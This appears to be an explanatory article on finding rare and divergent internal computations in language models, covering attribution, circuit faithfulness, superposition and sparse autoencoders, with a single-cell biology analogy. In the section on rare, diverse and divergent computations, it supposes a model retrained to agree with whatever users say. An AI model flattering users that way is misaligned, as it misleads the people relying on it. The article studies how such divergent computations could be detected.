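# Finding rare and divergent internal computations in neural networks

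## What rare and divergent computations are, and why averages hide them

Mechanistic interpretability studies how the internal parts of a trained neural network compute its outputs. Many of its methods run the network on hundreds of inputs and average the measurements. If the network uses one computation for nearly all of those inputs and another for a handful, the average describes the common computation and shows almost no trace of the rare one. Researchers have developed several ways to look for rare computations, and for divergent ones, which differ from a model's normal computation or from another model's.

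### The comparison with single cells

Biologists have the same problem with tissue. A cell makes RNA copies of the genes it is using, so counting RNA shows which genes are active. Bulk RNA sequencing counts the RNA of many cells together, which gives an average over a mixed population. *Single‑cell and spatial transcriptomics in chronic lung disease* (2026) describes how such averages mask rare and transitional cell states. Single-cell RNA sequencing counts each cell's RNA separately, gene by gene.

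In 2018, two groups concurrently used this technique to discover the pulmonary ionocyte, a type of cell in the lining of the airways. *Respiratory epithelial cell types, states and fates* (2023) calls it arguably the first new airway cell type that the technique revealed. Ionocytes make up about 1% of the cells in the lining, yet *CFTR-rich ionocytes mediate chloride absorption across airway epithelia* (2023) reports that they hold about half of the RNA for CFTR, the channel protein whose faulty gene causes cystic fibrosis. A bulk measurement would detect the CFTR RNA without showing which cells it came from.

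How much the ionocyte matters is less settled. *Next Decade Research in Asthma* (2025) cites newer work in which the much more common secretory cells account for most CFTR expression in human airways, though ionocytes still have the most per cell. *Mucins and CFTR* describes an experiment in which researchers genetically depleted the ionocytes in cultured human airway cells and saw no loss of CFTR-driven chloride secretion. Researchers who find a rare population still have to test what it does.

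After measuring cells one at a time, biologists still have to sort them into types. They usually run a clustering algorithm with a resolution setting that controls how finely it divides the data. Coarse settings hide small populations inside large ones. Fa, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Cell neighborhood topology directs rare cell population identification*, note that rare types often make up less than 1% of the cells profiled and that standard algorithms tend to merge or discard them. Across 20 datasets, their method, RareQ, found 110 of 133 rare types, while the next best method found 53. But raising the resolution can also create false divisions. On simple datasets in *Benchmarking computational methods for single-cell chromatin data analysis* (2024), which used data about which stretches of DNA are open in each cell, it merely split true groups at random, and the splits varied more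 from one random seed to the next.

An intermediate setting can both split common types and miss rare ones. *Rarity* (2023) reports a test on artificial data with three common and two rare cell types. At its default neighbourhood size, a widely used clustering algorithm split the common types into several clusters and failed to identify the rare ones as their share of the cells fell from 5% to 1% and then 0.5%.

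All of this carries over to networks, except that a network doesn't come with a list of parts to measure. A biologist starts with cells, each bounded by a membrane, and a known list of genes to count inside them. A researcher studying a network can easily separate the inputs and run them one by one, but has to choose the unit of analysis, and a different choice may reveal different computations.

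### The parts of a network

Most of the language models in this research are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a series of processing steps called layers. An activation is any number, or list of numbers, that the network computes along the way for a particular input. Activations change with every input, but the weights, which are set during training, stay the same.

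Each layer contains two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions in the text: a head working at one token gives a weight to each token it can see and brings in a mixture of their contents in those proportions. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately. It consists of neurons, units that take a weighted sum of the incoming numbers and pass it through a simple nonlinear function. Heads and MLPs communicate through the residual stream, the list of numbers that each position carries up through the layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step from one layer to the next as a sum (leaving out a rescaling operation):

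h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

Here h(ℓ) is the residual stream after layer ℓ, and h′(ℓ) is the stream after that layer's attention heads have added their output. When the rule is applied from the bottom layer to the top, the final stream equals the initial list of numbers plus the output of every component. Because these contributions are added together, a researcher can study what any one of them does.

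*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that the computations a network learns do not line up with the heads, neurons and layers that engineers built into it. Single neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated things. Whole layers seem too coarse, and some representations may span several of them. Many researchers therefore study features instead, which are properties of the input that the network represents. They usually model features as directions in the space of activations. The superposition hypothesis says that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, and sparse autoencoders are small auxiliary networks trained to separate those features.

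### From scores to a circuit

A mechanism is an internal computation that produces a given behaviour, described by its parts and how they interact. Researchers usually describe a mechanism as a circuit. They represent the network as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs, with a connection from one node to another if the second reads the first's output. The circuit is the part of the graph that they claim produces the behaviour. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) counts 32,491 connections in GPT-2 Small, an early and much-studied language model, and roughly a million in the larger Llama-3.1-8B. Both models nearly always continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". A circuit for that behaviour would contain a small fraction of those connections.

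Researchers find a circuit by ablation, which means replacing a component's output with a neutral or counterfactual value, such as zero, an average over many inputs, or the activation from another input, and watching what changes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common procedure, activation patching, as three runs. The network first processes the original sentence while the researcher stores its activations. It then processes a corrupted sentence that lacks the crucial cue, for instance with an unrelated name in place of the second "John". In the third run, the network processes one of these sentences again, but the researcher replaces one component's activation with its activation from the other sentence. If the corrupted activation spoils the answer to the original sentence, the network needed that component. If the original activation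 restores the answer on the corrupted sentence, that component is enough to bring it back. The kind of replacement value may change which circuit researchers find.

An attribution score estimates how much one component or connection contributes to the output on one input. Measuring this by ablation requires running the network once for every connection. That was practical for Rai and colleagues on GPT-2 but not on the larger models, where they estimated the scores from gradients, which measure how fast the output would change if an activation shifted slightly.

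Each score so far is for a single input. To find a circuit for a whole task, researchers average each connection's score over a dataset, rank the connections, and add them from the highest-ranked down until the circuit works well enough. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of language models trained on proteins, does the same with components instead of connections. It averages scores over 500 pairs of inputs, ranks the components by the size of their score, and searches for the circuit size at which performance crosses 85% of the full model's.

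That percentage is the circuit's faithfulness, the share of the full model's behaviour that the circuit reproduces when the researcher ablates everything outside it:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty))

Here m measures performance, usually by how much higher the network scores the right answer than a wrong one. Faithfulness compares m across three versions of the network: the intact one (full), one with only the circuit working (C), and one with everything ablated (empty). Suppose the intact network scores the right answer, "Mary", 4 points above "John", the circuit alone scores it 3 points above, and the empty network scores it 1 point below. The faithfulness is then (3 + 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.8.

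The score can fall below 0 or rise above 1. Rai and colleagues found a GPT-2 circuit for completing repeated sequences that scored −0.47 on sentences like the one about Mary, so it did worse there than the empty network. Another of their circuits, in a different model, scored 1.25 at recalling which object is in which box, so it did better than the intact network. When the empty network does about as well as the intact one, the denominator is close to zero and the score becomes too unstable to use. Rai and colleagues excluded one comparison for this reason.

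### Rare, diverse and divergent

A rare mechanism is one the network uses on a small fraction of inputs. Rarity therefore depends on the inputs as well as the network. A mechanism for reading Roman numerals would be rare on newspaper text but common on a list of popes.

A network shows mechanistic diversity when it uses different mechanisms on different inputs of the same task. None of these mechanisms has to be rare, since a network could split a task evenly between two.

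A divergent computation departs from a stated reference, and the term is meaningless without one. The reference may be another model or a trusted set, meaning inputs on which the researcher assumes the model computes normally.

These properties need not occur together. The Roman-numeral mechanism is rare but harmless, and it is not divergent if the trusted set contains a few Roman numerals. If a company retrains a model to agree with whatever its users tell it, the new computation may run in almost every conversation, making it common but still divergent from the original model. A search for small groups of unusual inputs would miss it. A comparison with a trusted set of the retrained model's own everyday conversations would also miss it, because the computation already runs in those conversations.

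Cell data also show that rare cells aren't always the most anomalous. Su, Ting and colleagues (2026), in *A New Framework for Explainable Rare Cell Identification in Single-Cell Transcriptomics Data*, ran an anomaly detector on 1,540 cells of one human cell line mixed with 16 of another, called Jurkat. The detector ranked each cell by how much it differed from the whole population. The three top-ranked cells belonged to the majority line, each unusual in different genes, and the 16 Jurkat cells ranked between 74th and 141st. Fa and colleagues used a mixture with the same totals but measured how tightly a cell's nearest neighbours connect to one another, and the Jurkat cells stood out on that measure. A small, coherent group can look unremarkable when a detector scores its members one at a time. The same could be true of ten inputs that share a rare mechanism, which is one reason sorting inputs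 into groups and flagging odd ones are separate methods.

### A worked example

Take a network that answers 1,000 test inputs correctly. On 990 of them it relies on connection a, and on the other 10 it relies on connection b. Each connection has an attribution score of 0.8 on the inputs where the network uses it and 0 on the rest. The averages are:

- connection a: (990 × 0.8) / 1,000 = 0.792
- connection b: (10 × 0.8) / 1,000 = 0.008

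Connection b matters as much on its ten inputs as connection a does on the other 990, but b's average score is 99 times smaller. A connection that contributed a trivial 0.01 on every input would have a higher average than b. Keeping only connections with an average above 0.05 would keep a and discard b. A connection that scores 0.8 on each input where it is used must be used on at least 63 of the 1,000 inputs to pass that cutoff.

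The faithfulness test does not detect that the circuit has lost the minority mechanism entirely. With only *a* in the circuit, the outputs for the 990 inputs are unchanged and score 1, while the outputs for the other 10 match those of the empty network and score 0. The mean is (990 × 1 + 10 × 0) / 1,000 = 0.99, well above the 80% or 85% that researchers commonly require. Similarly, a circuit that failed completely on 15% of inputs would meet an 85% threshold if it were perfect on the rest.

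Pooling can raise the circuit's faithfulness score further. Suppose the gap between the intact and the empty network is 5 points on each of the 990 inputs and 1 point on each of the 10. If the researcher sums m over the dataset before dividing, the faithfulness is 4,950 / 4,960, or about 0.998.

Scores for individual inputs would show ten zeros. Bayat Makou and colleagues list the masking of such per-input failures as a known problem with aggregate faithfulness. The zeros would still need explaining, because the example assumes that b belongs to a different mechanism, while in a real network two different circuits can carry out the same computation.

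Averaging is also less likely to hide a rare mechanism in a real circuit, which keeps many connections, than in a choice between two. Rai and colleagues mixed examples of two tasks in one dataset, varied the proportions in steps of 10%, and kept the top 5% of connections each time. In Llama-3.1-8B, with their main scoring method, the circuit from a mixed dataset mostly served the minority task about as well as a circuit built for that task alone. Five per cent of the model's million or so connections is about 50,000, which is probably enough to include many with low average scores. In GPT-2, 5% is only about 1,600 connections. There, the mixed circuit reached 0.88 of the dedicated circuit's faithfulness on the Mary-and-John task when that task made up 30% of the data, and matched it at 40%. Rai and colleagues warn that the method may only partly recover mechanisms behind a small subset of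 examples. The smallest minority they tested was 10% of the data, so the experiment doesn't show what happens at 1%, the share in the worked example.

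## Tasks that one network solves in several ways

The worked example assumed that a second mechanism existed. Studies of single tasks have found real cases in language models. These cases follow three patterns, which need different detection methods.

One pattern is switching, where the network uses one mechanism on some inputs and another on the rest. Attribution scores for single inputs can reveal switching because the high-scoring components differ between the two groups of inputs. Researchers can sort inputs by these scores automatically.

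A network can also add together contributions from several mechanisms on every input. The scores may then be similar across inputs, so sorting the inputs doesn't help. A researcher has to break down a single answer to see what each component contributed.

Finally, a backup mechanism contributes little until something disables the main one, so it can score close to zero on every input. To find it, a researcher has to ablate the main mechanism and then remeasure the other components. A single task can show more than one of these patterns.

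### Arithmetic

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They worked mainly on Llama3-8B, which treats each whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, and used only prompts that it completed correctly. Using activation patching, they found circuits for the four basic operations with an average faithfulness of 0.96. In these circuits, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position in the prompt, where the MLPs in the upper half of the network produce the answer. About 200 neurons in each of those layers, or 1.5%, were enough to do this.

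Most of these neurons respond to a simple numerical pattern. One neuron in layer 24 responds strongly to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, such as "226 − 68 =", whose answer is 158. It raises the scores of all 31 numbers in that range. Nikankin and colleagues also catalogued rules about a result's digits and about its remainder after division. Together, such rules can identify an answer that no single neuron determines. Suppose that the layer 24 neuron adds one point to every number in its range, a second neuron adds one point to numbers ending in 8, and a third adds one point to numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Then 158 gets three points and no other number gets more than two.

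Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics. They matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one rule. A neuron matched a rule if the rule covered at least 60% of the prompts to which the neuron contributed most. They listed the types of rule themselves after looking at the neurons, and they acknowledge that human expectations may have shaped the list.

For each rule, they then set all its neurons to zero and tested 100 prompts that fit the rule and 100 that didn't. Accuracy fell further on the prompts that fit, but the average fall was only 29 percentage points from a starting accuracy of 95%, partly because other rules still supported the right answer.

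The model therefore does arithmetic by adding the contributions of several rules, and which rules contribute depends on the numbers and the operation. Nikankin and colleagues compared pairs of operations and found that, on average, 54% of the neurons important for either operation were important for both.

Some of the rules are also rare mechanisms. Some neurons respond when the two numbers are equal, and in subtraction they raise the score of the answer 0. With numbers from 0 to 300 and no negative answers, only about 1 in 150 possible subtractions has two equal numbers. The search for important neurons averaged each neuron's effect over prompts, so it was more likely to miss a narrow rule like this than a broad one.

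### Retrieving an item from a list

To answer "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?", a model has to connect Ann with pie and retrieve her name. Earlier studies of short lists suggested that models do this by position, working out that pie is in the second clause and then retrieving the person from that clause. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested longer lists and found two more mechanisms. The lexical mechanism uses the word "pie" in the question to find the clause that contains it. The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer itself, which an earlier step in the network has found.

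Their experiment used pairs of texts for which each mechanism would produce a different word:

| | Original text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| Clause 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Clause 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Clause 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Clause 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

The researchers ran the model on the second text and stored the residual stream at the last token, just before the layers that retrieve the answer. They then inserted it at the same place in a run on the original text, which would otherwise produce "tea". If the inserted activation encodes a position (clause 2), the model should output "jam". If it encodes the name Ann, the model should look up Ann in the original text and output "ale". If it encodes a pointer to the word "pie", the model should output "pie".

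On lists of 20 clauses, the small model Gemma-2-2b-it relied almost entirely on the positional mechanism when the answer was in the first or last clause. In the middle clauses, that mechanism accounted for only about 20% of outputs, and which other mechanism the model used depended on the answer's place within its clause. In clauses with three items, the model relied mainly on the reflexive mechanism when the answer came first, on both the reflexive and lexical mechanisms when it came second, and mainly on the lexical mechanism when it came last.

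This is partly because a transformer's attention heads can only bring in information from earlier tokens. In "Tim loves tea", "tea" comes after "Tim", so nothing stored at "Tim" can link him to tea. To answer "Who loves tea?", the network first has to find Tim by another step and form a pointer to him.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues found this mixture in nine models with between 2 and 72 billion parameters. They summarised it in a formula for the score of the candidate answer in clause i:

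score(i) = w_pos · N(i; p, σ(p)²) + w_lex(l) · [i = l] + w_ref(r) · [i = r]

Here p, l and r are the clauses that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. N is a bell curve centred on p, and its width σ is greater when p is in the middle of the list. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The researchers fitted the weights w and the width σ to data from Gemma-2-2b-it.

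The formula's predictions scored 0.95 for agreement with the model's output probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. A version with only an exact position scored 0.44, lower than the 0.5 scored by giving every clause the same probability. The data were averages over 150 interventions for each combination of p, l and r, so individual outputs may fit less well. The formula also leaves out some interactions. For example, when the lexical and positional mechanisms pointed to nearby clauses, the lexical contribution grew and the positional one shrank.

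The three mechanisms mostly add together, with weights that depend on the input. At the ends of the list, position dominates, and the network comes close to switching to that mechanism alone. A dataset with questions about only the first and last clauses would make the other two mechanisms look unimportant.

### Facts and brackets

Factual recall is a purer case of adding. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) tested Pythia-2.8b, now an old model, on 106 handwritten prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". Their main method, direct logit attribution, converts each component's output into its own set of scores for possible next tokens. This works because the step from the summed residual stream to the model's final scores is almost linear. For attention heads, they split these scores further by the part of the prompt that the head drew on.

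They found four kinds of contribution to "Italy":

- Subject heads draw on "Colosseum" and raise the scores of Italy, Rome and other associations.
- Relation heads draw on "country" and raise Italy along with many other countries.
- Mixed heads draw on both parts of the prompt.
- MLPs raise many countries at once, without favouring the right one.

Across the dataset, these four supplied 18%, 24%, 27% and 30% of the correct answer's score, excluding several components that lowered it. Some contributions don't help answer the question. For example, given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still raises the score of "basketball".

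Chughtai and colleagues illustrate how the contributions of separate circuits add up with a network that tests whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds a point for even numbers, another adds a point for multiples of 3, and the network outputs yes if the total is above 1.5. Each circuit alone would accept many numbers that aren't divisible by 6, but together they are always right. One could equally call this a single mechanism with two parts, but Chughtai and colleagues count two mechanisms because each works independently and favours a different set of answers. Either way, averaging over inputs would not hide them, because they contribute on every input.

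The contributions can also conflict. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) studied how seven models close brackets in code. A line such as `print(str(str(123` needs three closing brackets, which the models write as a single token. All seven models were perfect when the line needed one or two brackets, but the four GPT-2 models always failed when it needed four. The researchers converted the output of each attention head and neuron into scores and checked whether the right number of brackets scored higher than the alternatives.

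A component counted as sound if it was at least 70% accurate on more than one of the four versions of the task. Few components were sound. In CodeLlama-7b, 27 of the 1,024 heads met the 70% mark on one version, six on two, and one on all four. That last head was almost 100% accurate, while the full model averaged 96%. The head is rare among components, but its mechanism isn't rare across inputs, because it favours the right answer on nearly all of them.

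GPT-2 XL scored 0% on lines that needed three or four brackets. Amplifying the outputs of just ten of its heads raised accuracy to about 100%. The network already contained components that favoured the right answer, but others outweighed them. In Pythia-6.9b, amplifying either of two sets of four heads was enough, and the sets had no head in common. This shows redundancy, but not how much the unmodified model relies on either set. The study used synthetic code and examined only components' direct contributions to the output, so it gives little evidence about the computations that feed them.

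### Mechanisms that act after damage

The Mary-and-John task provided the first known case of self-repair, in which a network partly compensates for an ablation. In GPT-2 Small, three attention heads known as name movers copy the right name to the output. *Copy Suppression* (2023) distinguishes two ways in which later heads partly compensate when researchers ablate all three. Only the first, in which backup heads attend more to the right name and copy it, resembles a spare mechanism. In the second, negative heads, which normally lower the score of a name they attend to, attend less to the right name and so lower its score less.

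*The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes similar compensation between whole layers. After the researchers ablated the attention heads in one layer, a later layer appeared to take over. Removing a component from such a network can therefore do little damage even if the component contributes a lot to the output. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same kind of compensation, though imperfect, across model sizes and families on ordinary text.

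Chughtai and colleagues avoided the problem by cutting only the direct path from each component to the output. Later components still received that component's contribution, so they had nothing to compensate for. In the sports prompts, cutting the subject heads' direct path raised the model's prediction error by 17%, while cutting the MLPs' direct path raised it by 483%.

Complete redundancy hides a mechanism from a search that ablates components one at a time. If either of two heads is enough to produce the right answer, ablating one changes nothing while the other remains, so both heads score zero on every input. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) presents a method for such cases that removes the main circuit, looks for formerly weak components that have become important, and adds them to the description of the circuit.

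A network can also recover from an ablation without a spare mechanism. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reviews work that attributes part of self-repair to LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size. If an ablation shrinks the stream, LayerNorm enlarges everything that remains, including other contributions to the right answer. The result also depends on the replacement value, which can push an activation outside the range the network normally produces.

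### What a failed intervention shows

Researchers often suspect a second mechanism because an intervention on the first one doesn't have the predicted effect on some inputs. The failure could also mean that they have described the first mechanism badly.

The list experiments contain both cases. Gur-Arieh and colleagues got outputs that matched one of the three mechanisms, but also many that matched none. The unmatched outputs clustered around the clause the positional mechanism pointed to, so they are better explained by that mechanism being imprecise in the middle of a long list than by a fourth mechanism. The model also returned Ann's drink or the word "pie" when those were far from that clause, which imprecision could not explain.

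The scores for different versions of the formula roughly show how much each explanation contributes. With only an exact position, agreement was between 0.42 and 0.46, depending on where the answer stood in its clause. Replacing the exact position with a bell curve raised agreement to between 0.69 and 0.84, closing between half and three quarters of the gap to the full formula. Keeping the exact position and adding the other two mechanisms raised it to about 0.85, closing roughly four fifths of the gap. The two improvements overlap, so there is no single correct way to divide the original failure between them. A researcher who tried only one could have concluded that it explained most of the failure.

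A wrong answer does not necessarily come from a different mechanism than a right one. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that Llama3-8B completed correctly with 50 that it got wrong. The wrong ones had more matching neurons on average, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer. This suggests that the model used the same bag of heuristics on both sets of prompts, but the heuristics worked less well on the ones it got wrong.

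In their 2026 study of mixed datasets, Rai and colleagues also made variants of single tasks, for instance by changing active sentences to passive ones. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others. Of 136 pairs, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one, and 7 in neither. Those 7 are the strongest evidence of different mechanisms. The 86 are harder to interpret, because one mechanism might include everything in the other, or the two might partly overlap.

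In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for retrieving the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that position but 0.27 on the eighth. Transfer between positions weakened gradually with distance, which looks more like a changing mixture of mechanisms than a switch between two.

A failed intervention is thus a reason to look for a second mechanism, but weak evidence that one exists. The evidence is much stronger if the proposed mechanism predicts one specific output and rival explanations predict another. Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran such a test on the reflexive mechanism, because their first experiment could not distinguish a pointer to "pie" from the finished answer "pie". They changed the second text so that its answer was "cod", a word absent from the original text. A finished answer should still make the model output "cod", but a pointer should not, because the original text has no "cod"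 to point to. The model did not answer "cod". It did when they made the same replacement one layer later, after retrieval, which rules out a general block on words missing from the text.

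## Neurons and learned features as units of analysis

The studies of arithmetic, lists and brackets mostly used units that engineers had built into the network. The choice of unit affects how many mechanisms a researcher counts. If one neuron takes part in two unrelated computations, ablating it disturbs both, and the researcher may count them as a single mechanism.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Olah compares understanding a neural network to reverse engineering a compiled computer program. The program's memory is a long string of numbers that makes sense only once the engineer has worked out which stretches hold which variables. A layer's activations are also a long list of numbers. Olah argues that researchers have to divide this list into parts they can understand separately, because a network has too many possible inputs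 for anyone to study its behaviour case by case.

### Five tests for a unit

Researchers don't agree on what the right parts are, but most of what they ask of a proposed unit comes down to five tests:

1. The unit responds to one thing, so a single description fits everything that activates it.
2. Intervening on it has the predicted effect. For example, forcing a "Paris" unit on should push the output towards Paris.
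3. Retraining recovers it. A researcher who repeats the procedure from a different random start finds the same unit.
4. The units together account for the behaviour, with little left over.
5. The description still holds on unusual inputs, unlike the ones that the researcher used to write it.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn against treating a unit's response as a cause of the model's behavior. For example, activations that predict when a model will refuse a request may play no part in the refusal, because something in an earlier layer could produce both.

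Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) set a stricter standard in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). A unit that responds only to blue squares would still fail this standard, since it divides into "blue" and "square".

The search for rare mechanisms depends heavily on testing descriptions of neurons and features with unusual inputs, because a description based on a thousand ordinary sentences may be wrong for the few inputs on which the network does something different.

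### Neurons

Neurons are already part of the network, so everyone who studies the same network finds the same ones. Together they also reproduce all the variation in the network's activations. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) scores units by R², the share of this variation they can reproduce, and neurons score 1.

Olah argues that we should expect features to often line up with neurons, because the nonlinear function in an MLP acts on each neuron separately. This favours storing one feature per neuron, much as programmers tend to group information into bytes when a processor works on bytes.

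Many neurons nevertheless respond to more than one thing. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) defines a polysemantic neuron as one that responds to many unrelated features, and shows a neuron that responds to two types of animal faces and also to car bodies. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that neurons in the first MLP layer of language models are often extremely polysemantic.

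This makes interventions hard to interpret, because silencing the face-and-car neuron to study faces also disturbs the processing of cars. The problem may not show up within one narrow task. Nikankin and colleagues got roughly the effects they predicted when they silenced neurons, but their prompts contained only arithmetic, so the experiment doesn't show what else those neurons do.

If retraining leaves the network fixed, its neurons stay the same and there is nothing to recover. A stricter test would train a second network from scratch and look for the same neurons in it. The researcher would have to match neurons between the two networks before comparing them, because their order is arbitrary. Shuffling the neurons in a layer along with their connections leaves the layer's output unchanged.

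### Three features in two dimensions

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. A network with too few neurons to have one for each feature can represent each feature as a direction, meaning a particular combination of neurons.

Suppose a network has to store three features in two numbers. It can place their directions 120 degrees apart:

- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.87)
- C = (−0.5, −0.87)

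When several features are present, the network stores the sum of their directions. To measure how strongly a feature is present, a later layer multiplies the stored numbers by the matching numbers in that feature's direction, adds the results, and replaces any negative total with zero.

| Features present | Stored numbers | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
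| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scheme is exact when one feature is present. When two are present, each reading falls to half its correct value. When all three are present, their directions cancel out, so the result is the same as when none are present.

Superposition therefore works well only if features rarely occur together. If each of the three is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, only about 1% of the inputs that contain any of them contain more than one. If each is present in half of all inputs, the figure is 57%.

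Each of the two stored numbers depends on more than one feature. The first is 1 when A is present and −0.5 when B or C is, so a researcher who studied only that number would find a unit that responds to all three.

According to *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026), networks in general have far fewer neurons than features, but far more neurons than features active at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* predicts more polysemantic neurons where features are rarer. This fits the image network InceptionV1, whose later layers detect rarer, higher-level features and contain more polysemantic neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* expresses much less confidence that the neat geometry of small examples carries over to real networks.

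If the prediction holds, the features behind a rare mechanism are among the least likely to have their own neurons. Searching neuron by neuron would then work worst for the mechanisms that are already hard to detect in averages.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the directions from the activations alone. Researchers train it in four steps:

1. They run the network on a large body of text and record the activation x at one place in the network, such as the residual stream after a chosen layer, for every token.
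2. An encoder turns x into a much longer list of numbers, f₁ to fₙ. Each is a weighted sum of the numbers in x plus a constant, with negative results replaced by zero.
3. A decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of directions from a learned dictionary: x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ, where b is a constant offset.
4. The training procedure adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce a loss, averaged over all tokens.

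Each entry in the dictionary is a latent. Latent i has a direction dᵢ, which stays fixed after training, and an activation fᵢ, which changes with the input. The loss has two parts:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the squared distance between the original activation and its reconstruction. The second is a sparsity penalty, the sum of all the latents' activations, each multiplied by the length of its direction. Without that multiplication, an SAE could shrink the penalty by making every fᵢ tiny and every dᵢ long. A higher λ gives fewer active latents but a less accurate reconstruction. A popular variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest activations.

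In the three-feature example, A, B and C add up to zero, so the point (1, 0) equals A and also equals 2A + B + C. Both descriptions reconstruct the point perfectly, but the penalty is λ for the first and 4λ for the second, so training favours the first, which has only one active latent.

This loss has no term for meaning or for how the rest of the network uses the activation. As Joshi and colleagues point out, a trained SAE by itself shows only that a sparse description reproduces the activations well. It does not show whether the SAE's latents are good units of analysis.

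### Latents compared with neurons

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial language model made by Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token.

An SAE would add little if its latents just duplicated neurons from earlier layers. To check, the researchers correlated a random sample of latents from the smallest SAE with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of the latents, the most correlated neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less.

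They then compared 100 random latents with 100 random neurons. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, wrote an explanation of what activated each unit and used it to predict the unit's activations on new text. The predictions were significantly better for the latents. The researchers also read examples for 50 latents and 50 neurons and found that the neurons typically fired in several unrelated contexts.

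Joshi and colleagues cite evidence that automated explanations can score highly even on random structure. A high score for latents alone would therefore be weak evidence, but the gap between latents and neurons, measured in the same way, is stronger evidence.

Latents are most specific when they fire strongly. The strongest activations of one latent were nearly all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, while weaker ones also occurred on references to other bridges and tourist attractions.

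Researchers tested selected latents by fixing their activations. When they fixed the bridge latent at ten times its highest natural activation, the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. A better test used a latent that fires on code for functions that add numbers. The researchers fixed it at five times its maximum while the model read a function that multiplies its two inputs. When asked for the output on 1 and 2, the model answered 3 instead of 2 and explained that the function returns a sum. Few other explanations would predict that mistake. But the researchers chose latents with clear interpretations, and activations this large are far outside the network's normal range.

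Latents account for less of the network than neurons do. The three SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. Hu and colleagues measured an R² of only 48.8% for the learned features they tested. Explained variance is also an imperfect guide to behaviour, because a small part of an activation could control a rare output.

The evidence on how learned features behave on unusual inputs is mixed. The bridge latent fired on descriptions of the bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, even though the SAE was trained only on text. But Joshi and colleagues report that interventions that look effective on benchmarks often fail when the kind of input changes.

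### Splitting and absorption

The latents also depend on the size of the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in the 1-million-latent SAE. The 4-million SAE had two narrower latents in its place, and the 34-million SAE had eleven. Researchers call this feature splitting. It would do little harm if the narrower latents simply divided up the inputs that activate the general one, since a researcher could group them again.

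Absorption is more troublesome. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, describe a case with one latent for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". The "lion" latent may stop the general one from firing on that word, even though it starts with L.

The sparsity penalty favors SAEs in which a latent fails to fire on some inputs that have its feature. Suppose the network represents "starts with L" and "lion" as two perpendicular directions of length 1. If the SAE has a latent for each, the word "lion" activates both, and the penalty is 2λ. If the "lion" latent's direction is instead the sum of the two, that latent alone reconstructs the same activation. The sum has length √2, so the penalty falls to about 1.41λ. The "starts with L" latent then fires on "lamp" and "letter" but not on "lion".

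The examples that activate the general latent all start with L, so a researcher who looks only at them will miss its errors, which are the words starting with L that don't activate it. Templeton and colleagues say they found it hard to measure how reliably a latent fires on all the text that fits its description, and absorption is one way a latent can fail to do so.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give an example in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, from SAEs trained on a text-embedding model. In a dictionary of 512 latents, one latent fired on at least 88% of inputs starting with each of "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". In a dictionary of 2,048, the closest equivalent still fired on every "ah" input but on only 24% of "ab" inputs, 34% of "ap" inputs and 39% of "as" inputs. Other latents had taken over those three beginnings.

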